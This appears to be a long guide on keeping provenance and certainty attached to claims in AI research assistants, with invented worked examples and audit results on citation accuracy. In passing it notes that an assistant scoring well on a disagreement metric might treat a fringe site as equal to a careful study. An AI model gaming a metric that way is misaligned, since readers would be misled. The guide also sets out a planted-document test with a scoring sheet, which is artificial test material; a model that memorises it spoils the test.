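A certainty grade helps a reader only if it stays with its claim. Several components of a research assistant may rewrite a claim before it reaches the finished report, and any of them can drop the storyteller's name or the word "perhaps". In *Scientific slop*, Greenbaum (2026) calls this gradual loss of provenance "epistemic blurring" and warns that it can spread through the databases that later AI systems learn from. An assistant can guard against it by keeping each claim's source, origin, checks and grade in a *provenance record* and writing the report from that record.

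### Two completed entries

The table gives one entry for the Pachena Bay story and one for an invented case in which a local history website accuses a Manchester mill owner of burning down his own mill, and cites a letter in his family's papers.

| Field | Folkloric claim | Archival claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | A wave destroyed a village at Pachena Bay on the night of the great earthquake of January 1700 | The owner of a mill in Ancoats set fire to it in 1839 to collect the insurance |
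| Source | A story that Chief Louis Nookmis told in 1964, in the 2005 article by Ludwin and colleagues | An unsigned web page that cites the letter |
| Passage | The article's translation, where people on low ground have no time to reach their canoes | "Family letters show that he set the fire himself" (the page's words, not the letter's) |
| Source type | Oral tradition | Unpublished letter, known only from a web page |
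| Earliest known origin | The 1964 recording; Nookmis had the story from his grandfather's father, born about 1800 | The web page, posted in 2009 |
| Level of access | Quoted by someone who saw it | Letter not found; a catalogue lists a box of family papers |
| Independence | One story; the 1991 book and the 2005 article both go back to the recording | One origin; three other pages repeat its wording |
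| Checks | Teller's name corrected by his descendant; no dig at the village site | Catalogue and two Manchester newspapers searched; box unopened |
| Grade | Low | Very low |
| Retrieved or learned | Retrieved | Retrieved, from the page only |

The arson claim drops three levels from high because nobody can examine the letter, identify its writer or find a second origin.

The exact statement comes first because every other field depends on it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, also starts with the claim in its author's words, including quantifiers such as "all" or "most". The checker then logs where each later departure from that wording occurs and its type, such as a narrower scope. When the statement is recorded exactly, a reader can see that evidence for a wave at one village doesn't support a sentence about villages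 all along the coast.

The assistant should fill in the last field when it opens the page, since models are bad at working out later where they got a claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording the period for which an item is valid and whether other evidence conflicts with it. Dating the catalogue search in the arson entry is useful because an archivist might add the letter to the catalogue next year.

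### How summaries lose their limits

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It classed conclusions as generalised if they described whole categories of people instead of the people studied, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. For example, one study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

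Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with specialists who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. The standard is strict, since even a harmless change of tense counts as a generalisation. The newest models tested date from March 2025.

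More recent models still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 74.8% of rewrites, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 55.7%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 was an exception on the news task, raising certainty in 15.1% of rewrites and lowering it in about 31%. These rates are rough, because people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

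Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty also made increases in certainty about as common as decreases. A specific instruction may therefore work better than a general demand for accuracy, though the two studies used different models and measures. Their results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised conclusions at the lowest setting, while Belem and colleagues found more changes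 in certainty, so lowering the temperature isn't a reliable fix.

### Where the record goes missing

A research system summarises its material several times. The full provenance record is untested, but experiments support some of the precautions in this table.

| Stage | What tends to go missing | What to carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippet | The title page, any fiction label, the surrounding text | The address, and a note that nobody has opened the page |
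| Notes | Doubts, and the name of the person who made the claim | The passage word for word, with the rest of the record |
| Summary of summaries | Which source supports which part, and how many origins there are | An entry number for each claim, linked to the original passage |
| Final draft | The grade and the reasons for it | Wording that fits the record |

Evidence can be lost before a model makes any mistake. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies two points where it disappears completely. The software may shorten a search result to fit a limit before the model reads it, and one component may produce a finding but never pass it on. An entry should therefore note when the assistant has read only part of a document.

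*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) illustrates how an assistant's notes can omit the uncertainty of a claim. A user mentions that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the assistant stores the promotion as a fact, without recording that it was hearsay. A later component then gives Alice access to a system she was never meant to have.

The way a note records doubt affects whether the doubt survives when the note is compressed. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" and one with the same doubt in brackets. Two models then compressed each note along with seven others into a total of 12 or 25 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30.3% of the time when it was labelled and 14.4% when it was in brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56.1% and 40.8% of the time. Making the bracketed text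 longer didn't help. Real systems seldom compress notes this hard, so the difference between the forms is more informative than the rates. The labels helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, so giving each source its own entry may work better.

A label may have no effect even if it stays with the claim. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents acted on how confidently a stored note was phrased, paid little attention to its source, and ignored warning tags that researchers added afterwards. The note should therefore express doubt both in its label and in the wording of the claim, as in "Nookmis told a story in which a wave destroyed the village".

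The next component also needs to know why a claim is doubtful. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a choice between two nearly equal options looks the same as a confident one once a component has passed it on. In the paper's experiments, passing on a signal of uncertainty made every model tested less overconfident. The paper argues that a single score can't convey the reason for a doubt, and proposes passing on part of the model's internal state instead. A written reason, such as "one origin, box unopened", has the advantage that a person can check it.

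One experiment supports giving the final writer the original passages. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from the researcher notes in Nvidia's AI-Q system. When they replaced those notes with snippets from the cited pages, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had about the same effect. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gains could be quite small. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores each quotation with its web address and passes both to the writing stage without a model rewriting them.

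A quotation also needs enough context to show what it refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. An assistant doing historical research could make the same mistake by copying £400 from the ledger line for another mill. Searching the ledger for "£400" would then appear to confirm the claim.

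Later components can add to an entry, but they should raise its grade or level of access only when they record a new check.

### Technical aids and their limits

The World Wide Web Consortium publishes a standard called PROV for describing where data came from. It links *entities*, such as a recording or an article, to the *activities* that produced them and to the *agents*, people or programs, responsible. PROV could show that Ludwin and colleagues' article drew on a translation of Nookmis's recording. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe that such a history doesn't show whether a source supports a particular claim. They propose adding links labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". They answer the objection that this would take too much work by arguing that checking reports by hand afterwards can easily take more work than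 writing them, while software could check each link in milliseconds. Someone would still have to label the links correctly.

PROV can describe only the documents that an assistant opened. For claims the model learned in training, a developer can attach an identifier to each training document and train the model to output the identifier when it uses that document. But the model generates the identifier just as it generates other text, so the identifier can be wrong. Thousands of documents may also contain the same fact. Matching the output to training text, as OLMoTrace does, can't establish where a claim came from either.

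Some systems write an answer first and then search for pages to cite. This can turn up good support for a true statement, but the citation doesn't show where the system got the statement. The search also favours pages that support the answer, so if the answer repeats a popular hoax, the system could easily find a page to cite for it. An assistant that adds a citation this way should create a new entry for the page, trace the claim from there and search for evidence against it.

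Software can also check whether a note leaves out a doubt expressed in its source. Kwon's tool in *FACTWASH* does this mainly with lists of words. In text it had not been tuned on, it found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because there are so many ways to express doubt or name a source. On a smaller sample, asking a language model about one sentence at a time raised the share of hedges found from 62% to 79%, and of attributions from 45% to 60%. Both methods still missed many, so a note that passes either check may have left out a doubt.

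### Wording the claim

The sentence that states a claim should also identify the kind of source, because readers often skip footnotes and a note in brackets is easily lost when someone summarises the report. "Reportedly" is a poor substitute because it omits who made the claim.

| Source | Vague wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Accounts of the period describe | In her novel *Mary Barton*, Gaskell portrays |
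| Oral tradition | Native legend holds | In a story that Chief Louis Nookmis told in 1964 |
| Fringe book | Some researchers believe | Immanuel Velikovsky claimed in 1950, and specialists rejected |
| Archive record that one author has seen | Archives show | According to Martin Allen, who cites a letter in the file |

An assistant needs separate words for how likely a claim is and how strong the evidence for it is. It is very likely that some Manchester mill hands ate potatoes for supper in the 1840s, even if the only source an assistant has found is a novel. If the assistant translates a low evidence grade as "unlikely", it makes a new claim that it hasn't checked. A sentence can give both the likelihood and the evidence: "The mill probably had a fire in 1839, although the only record found so far is one line in an insurer's ledger."

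Models often hide disagreements between sources. *ConflictScore* gave three models 100 questions along with documents that disagreed about the answers. About half of the claims in each model's answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking for balance barely changed this share. It fell from 51.3% to 50.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, and the most strongly worded prompt raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. However, the measure counts documents without weighing their quality, so an assistant trying to score well on it might treat a fringe website as equal to a careful study.

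A report should give the better-supported view first, state what each side relies on, and count a claim's origins rather than the pages that repeat it. For the Australian stories of drowned land, it should set Henige's objection beside Nunn and Reid's dating and add that no independent evidence dates the stories. A report doesn't need to mention a disagreement that the original source resolves. For example, the Australian War Memorial names the wrong newspaper for Machen's story, but the original issue shows which paper published it.

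An assistant should usually leave out a claim if its grade is very low and the answer doesn't depend on it. It should also leave out an unsupported accusation against a living person, even if it could add a qualification, because readers tend to remember the accusation. But if the user asked about a false claim, or is likely to come across it elsewhere, the report should mention it and explain what is wrong with it. For example, someone who asks about bixonimania needs to know that a researcher invented it.

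### One paragraph, rewritten

Suppose a user asks what happened in the Ancoats mill fire of 1839. The assistant has read the insurer's ledger, *Mary Barton*, a legend in a collection printed in 1902, and the website that accuses the owner. (Everything except the novel is invented.) Its first draft reads:

> Manchester's mill workers lived in constant fear of fire. In 1839 a mill in Ancoats burned down, a disaster Elizabeth Gaskell recorded in *Mary Barton*. The doors were locked, and forty workers died. Letters in the archives prove that the owner started the fire to collect the insurance.

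After checking the records, it writes:

> An insurer's ledger records a £400 payment for a fire at a mill in Ancoats, Manchester, in 1839, but not how much of the mill burned. In a local legend first printed in 1902, forty workers died behind locked doors, but two Manchester newspapers from 1839 mention no deaths. One website accuses the owner of arson, citing a letter that no named person has quoted. Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Mary Barton* (1848) includes a mill fire, but nothing connects it with this one.

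| First draft | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "lived in constant fear" | One novelist can't establish what workers felt | Left out |
| "burned to the ground" | The ledger entry reads only "loss by fire" | The payment, with what it leaves open |
| "a disaster that Elizabeth Gaskell recorded" | Gaskell wrote fiction and may never have heard of this fire | Identified as a novel, without the supposed link |
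| "forty workers died" | A legend appears as fact | Identified as a legend, with its date and the result of the newspaper search |
| "Letters in the archives prove" | The assistant has seen no letter, and neither has any named witness | Attributed to the website, with the reason for doubt |

The newspapers' silence is some evidence because forty deaths in one mill would have been hard to leave out. The arson claim stays in because it answers the user's question, and anyone who searches for the fire will probably find the website.

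### Keeping the report readable

A report in which every sentence begins "it is possible that" is tiring to read, and the reader can't tell a serious doubt from a routine one. The rewritten paragraph is also longer, at 84 words instead of 51. Most of the extra words give information, such as the size of the payment and the date of the legend, but a user in a hurry may not want it. A short answer can drop the weak claims, leaving 15 words that need no further qualification: "According to its insurer's ledger, a mill in Ancoats had a £400 fire in 1839."

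An assistant can also qualify only the claims that need it. For example, it can state without a hedge that Gaskell published *Mary Barton* in 1848. The full provenance records can go in an appendix, where a reader who doubts a sentence can look up its entry.

An editor who knows how much doubt each sentence should express can fix repetitive hedges. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for this, in which the editing model receives the answer with a confidence level attached to each sentence and must remove repetitive phrasing without changing those levels. Rewriting often changes certainty, so the assistant should compare the edited text with the records again. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions for this check, such as whether a summary has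 turned a hypothesis into a fact or one study's claim into a general consensus.

One introductory sentence, such as "The following accounts come from stories recorded between 1860 and 1964," can give the source for a group of similar claims. This reads well, but a person or another assistant may later copy one of the claims without the introduction. Claims that would mislead on their own, such as the accusation of arson, need the attribution in the same sentence.

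## Checking a finished report

Readers usually have to decide whether to rely on a finished report without seeing the notes behind it. Careful wording doesn't guarantee that the report is reliable, because an assistant can attribute a claim to a specific page that doesn't contain it. For each citation, readers can check whether the cited work exists, is accessible, supports the claim, and is suitable evidence for it.

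### Four checks on a citation

| Check | What the reader does | A citation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Looks up the title and author in a catalogue or database | A ghost reference to a journal article |
| It opens | Follows the link, or orders the book or file | A web page that has gone offline |
| It supports the sentence | Finds the passage and compares it with the sentence, including any conditions | The 1980 letter about hospital patients, cited for people who take opioids at home |
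| It is fit to support the sentence | Finds out what the document is and how its author could know | *Mary Barton*, cited for a real mill fire |

If a sentence about a mill fire cites the novel *Mary Barton*, it passes every check except the last. A sentence citing the forged Himmler papers would have done the same in early 2005, before the forgery was exposed.

Most automated audits leave out the third check, fitness. Software can test a link by requesting the page, and a language model can compare a sentence with the page using only those two texts. Fitness often depends on facts that appear in neither, such as where a story was first printed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking claims against their citations confuses support from a text with support from scientific consensus. Such checking also misses claims that have no citation.

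*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 cited sources on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity and authority. *NewsBench* (2026) grades sources by type and by whether a state controls them. Deductions for sources cited outside their area of competence are planned but not yet in place. Neither benchmark's scores show whether a page is suitable evidence for the sentence that cites it.

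Real citations can still be badly unsuitable. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit in which one research system invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. Readers are unlikely to notice this problem from the prose. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), answers that cited untrustworthy sources were no worse than others in fluency, topicality or scope.

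### What audits have found

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten commercial models and agents. When a link failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented. Among 168,021 links from three other models, 8.2% failed, with rates from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

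Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The higher figure comes mostly from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than six of the eight search models. The archive test can also count a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never copied it, as may happen with a small record office's page.

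Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell from as much as 16.0% to below 1%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one must still check that the new page supports the sentence that cites it.

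Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined the third check more closely in *Cited but Not Verified*. They asked 14 models to research questions drawn from a set of 130 and write reports with citations. Software paired each sentence with its cited pages and tested the links. A language model then used the first 5,000 characters of each page to judge whether it was on the right topic, and also judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models, all older than the best models of December 2026.

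| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the sentences are accurate.

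Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools. The next table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues describe the average fall as about 42%, but it is 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. They attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but their scoring may contribute. The judge compares a sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Longer research probably produces more of those sentences.

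The judge may also be too strict. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built on the same method and tested eight models as judges. The judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their sentences. If a judge's error rates are known, a reader can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − share of bad citations accepted) ÷ (share of good citations accepted − share of bad citations accepted)

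Suppose a judge accepts 75% of good citations and 5% of bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 54.2% in the main test would then mean that about 70% of its citations were good, since (54.2 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) is 0.70. The remaining 30% is still a lot of bad citations, but the difference between 54.2% and 70% is large enough that nobody should treat the published scores as exact.

In an earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (August 2025), Venkit, Zhou and colleagues found a problem that checking citations alone would miss. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. For every statement in an answer, they recorded which sources it cited and which of the listed sources supported it, whether cited or not. The table shows the five systems running in a research mode.

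| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% |

More than half of Perplexity's citations were sound, but it averaged only one citation for every five statements, and its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. A reader who checked only the citations would have greatly overrated it. These figures come from a language model's judgements, which correlated only moderately with people's (0.62) on 100 items. *DeepTRACE* and *Cited but Not Verified* used different questions and scoring methods, so comparing their scores can't show whether research assistants improved between 2025 and 2026.

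### How many claims to check

A report can drift from what the user asked even if every citation is correct, so the reader should compare it with the original question before checking any citations. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 review 100 reports from each of two systems, and it flagged 51 from one and 7 from the other for this kind of drift.

The reader should then mark and check every claim that the conclusion depends on, whether or not it has a citation. One way to find these claims is to cross out a claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. If the assistant supplied a provenance record, the reader can start from the stored passage but should still open the source.

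For the remaining claims, a random sample is enough. The reader numbers them and lets a random number generator choose, because people picking by eye may favour claims that look odd or are easy to check. Suppose the reader checks 60 and finds no errors. If a proportion *p* of the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

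(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The reader can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this limit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the rule in reverse, with about 3 ÷ q checks needed to certify an error rate of q.

| Claims checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
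|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. The reader should then look for similar errors, for example by checking every other claim that cites the same source. If the report has only 100 remaining claims, the formula gives too high a bound. If 60 of them are checked and all are correct, then the 100 contain at most three errors, at the same level of confidence.

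The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 60% of them, the upper bound on the error rate can be no lower than 8.1% (4.9% ÷ 0.6, before rounding). At a true error rate of 5%, a report with 200 claims would contain ten wrong ones. A general sample may also include very few claims from novels, legends or unverifiable records, so the reader should check all of those, or draw a separate sample if there are many.

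### A test with planted documents

Someone who uses the same assistant regularly can also test how it handles doubtful sources. The test proposed here has no published results. The assistant answers using only eight documents and a small archive catalogue, all about an invented event, in this case a dam failure in 1871 above a town called Calderby. The user asks what caused the failure and what happened to the town.

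| Document | Claim in it | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Short story in a local newspaper, with no heading | A girl rang the church bell and saved the school | Leave out, or identify as fiction |
| Satirical pamphlet | The water company billed the victims for the water | Leave out, or explain as mockery of the company |
| Legend printed in 1902 | Forty labourers lie buried in the dam wall | Leave out, or attribute as a story people told |
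| Web page citing a letter that the catalogue doesn't list | The engineer had warned the company | Leave out, or explain that the letter can't be found |
| Coroner's register with odd spellings | 23 people died | Use |
| Vicar's weather diary from a little-known archive | No rain had fallen for nine days | Use |
| Recording of a named survivor, matched by a surveyor's mark | The water reached the second step of the chapel | Use, with the speaker's name |
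| Official inquiry | A pipe through the wall had leaked | Use |

The last four documents are reliable, but some of them look strange. Dry weather before a dam failure is surprising, for example, and an overly suspicious assistant might reject the diary. The scoring sheet penalises this:

| What the report does | Points |
|---|---|
| States a claim from a doubtful document as fact | −2 |
| Leaves that claim out | 0 |
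| Includes it and describes the source correctly | +1 |
| Uses a claim from a good document correctly | +1 |
| Omits or wrongly doubts a claim from a good document | −1 |

An assistant that believes everything scores −4, because it loses eight points on the doubtful documents and gains four on the others. One that rejects everything also scores −4. An assistant that uses the good claims and leaves out the doubtful ones without mentioning them scores 4 out of a possible 8. Unlike this scoring, the SMeL Test gives no credit for reporting a story's claim as fiction.

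The tester should give the assistant its ordinary instructions, since a special warning could make it sceptical of every source. One run proves little, so the tester should repeat the test with new names and figures. The tester should sometimes let the assistant find the doubtful documents late, when the systems that Zhu and colleagues tested were most easily misled. The tester should also ask a second question, such as what stories people told about the disaster, to check whether the assistant can use the legend when it is the right source.

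### Who should do the checking

| Checker | Evidence | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Eight models rejected about 86% to nearly 100% of altered claims, but also 18% to 47% of sound citations | About 11 minutes for a paper with 60 claims |
| Trained reader | Students found 5.6 problems per paper alone, and 9.4 with a model's help | 96 minutes alone, 25 with help |
| Specialist | 60.8% accurate alone, 90.9% after reviewing models' verdicts | At least 25 minutes a claim, on average |

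The figures for the second model's accuracy come from Leung and colleagues, who altered about 60% of the claims in a report on 25 subjects. The alterations included wrong dates, swapped causes and effects, and links to real pages on the wrong topic. Judges caught most of them, and expensive judges were not reliably better than cheap ones. The figures for sound citations come from only about 115 examples in that report. A less strict citation checker in *ScientistCrew* (2026) flagged every planted miscitation in three runs and raised no false alarms about the untouched citations.

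Models are cheap enough to use for checking every citation. *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 634 seconds per manuscript, mostly to fetch the sources. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) reports that one of its checkers costs about 1.1 cents per citation. *DEER* (2025) describes a checker that costs 95 cents per thousand claims and was 77.0% accurate on original claims and 88.5% accurate on altered ones. Huang and colleagues' checker, which also searches the wider literature, was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. These accuracies come from different tests, so they don't show how much accuracy improves with cost.

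A second model should look for evidence beyond the pages the first searched, and a person should settle disagreements. Six models helped to label Leung and colleagues' test. When they disagreed about whether a page supported a claim, each matched the human verdict only 43% to 67% of the time.

In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers rather than research reports. With the FactReview system's help, they found more problems in about a quarter of the time, not counting the time the system took to prepare its analysis. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, offer a scoring sheet for human readers that includes questions about whether sources are authoritative. Their three reviewers noticed that OpenAI's and Google's tools cited Facebook and Reddit and relied on survey papers instead of original sources. The trial covered only three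 countries' language research, and the reviewers were the authors themselves.

Huang and colleagues had specialists check claims from reports on questions in their own fields, including some hidden test claims whose answers were already known. The specialists, who held or were studying for doctorates, judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 test claims were false, someone who marked every claim unsupported would have scored about 84%. When the specialists first reviewed a model's verdicts and evidence, their accuracy rose to 80%, compared with about 73% for the model alone. The model's input led them to correct their answers on 22.4% of the claims and to abandon right answers on 2.8%. Accuracy reached 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers, although seeing the same claims again may also have helped.

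The work took over 400 hours for 944 claims. At that rate, a sample of 60 would take about 25 hours, which few readers have time for. Checking only whether a cited page supports a sentence should be much quicker, because it doesn't require searching the literature, as the specialists had to do.

None of these studies tested whether a checker would recognise a novel or a legend as the wrong kind of source. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to have a model check every link and passage, and a person review the problems it flags and the claims that support the conclusion. A specialist can cover more of the report by reviewing its sources than by reviewing each sentence, because sixty claims may depend on only ten documents. A historian of Victorian Manchester, for example, can recognise *Mary Barton* as a novel without looking it up.
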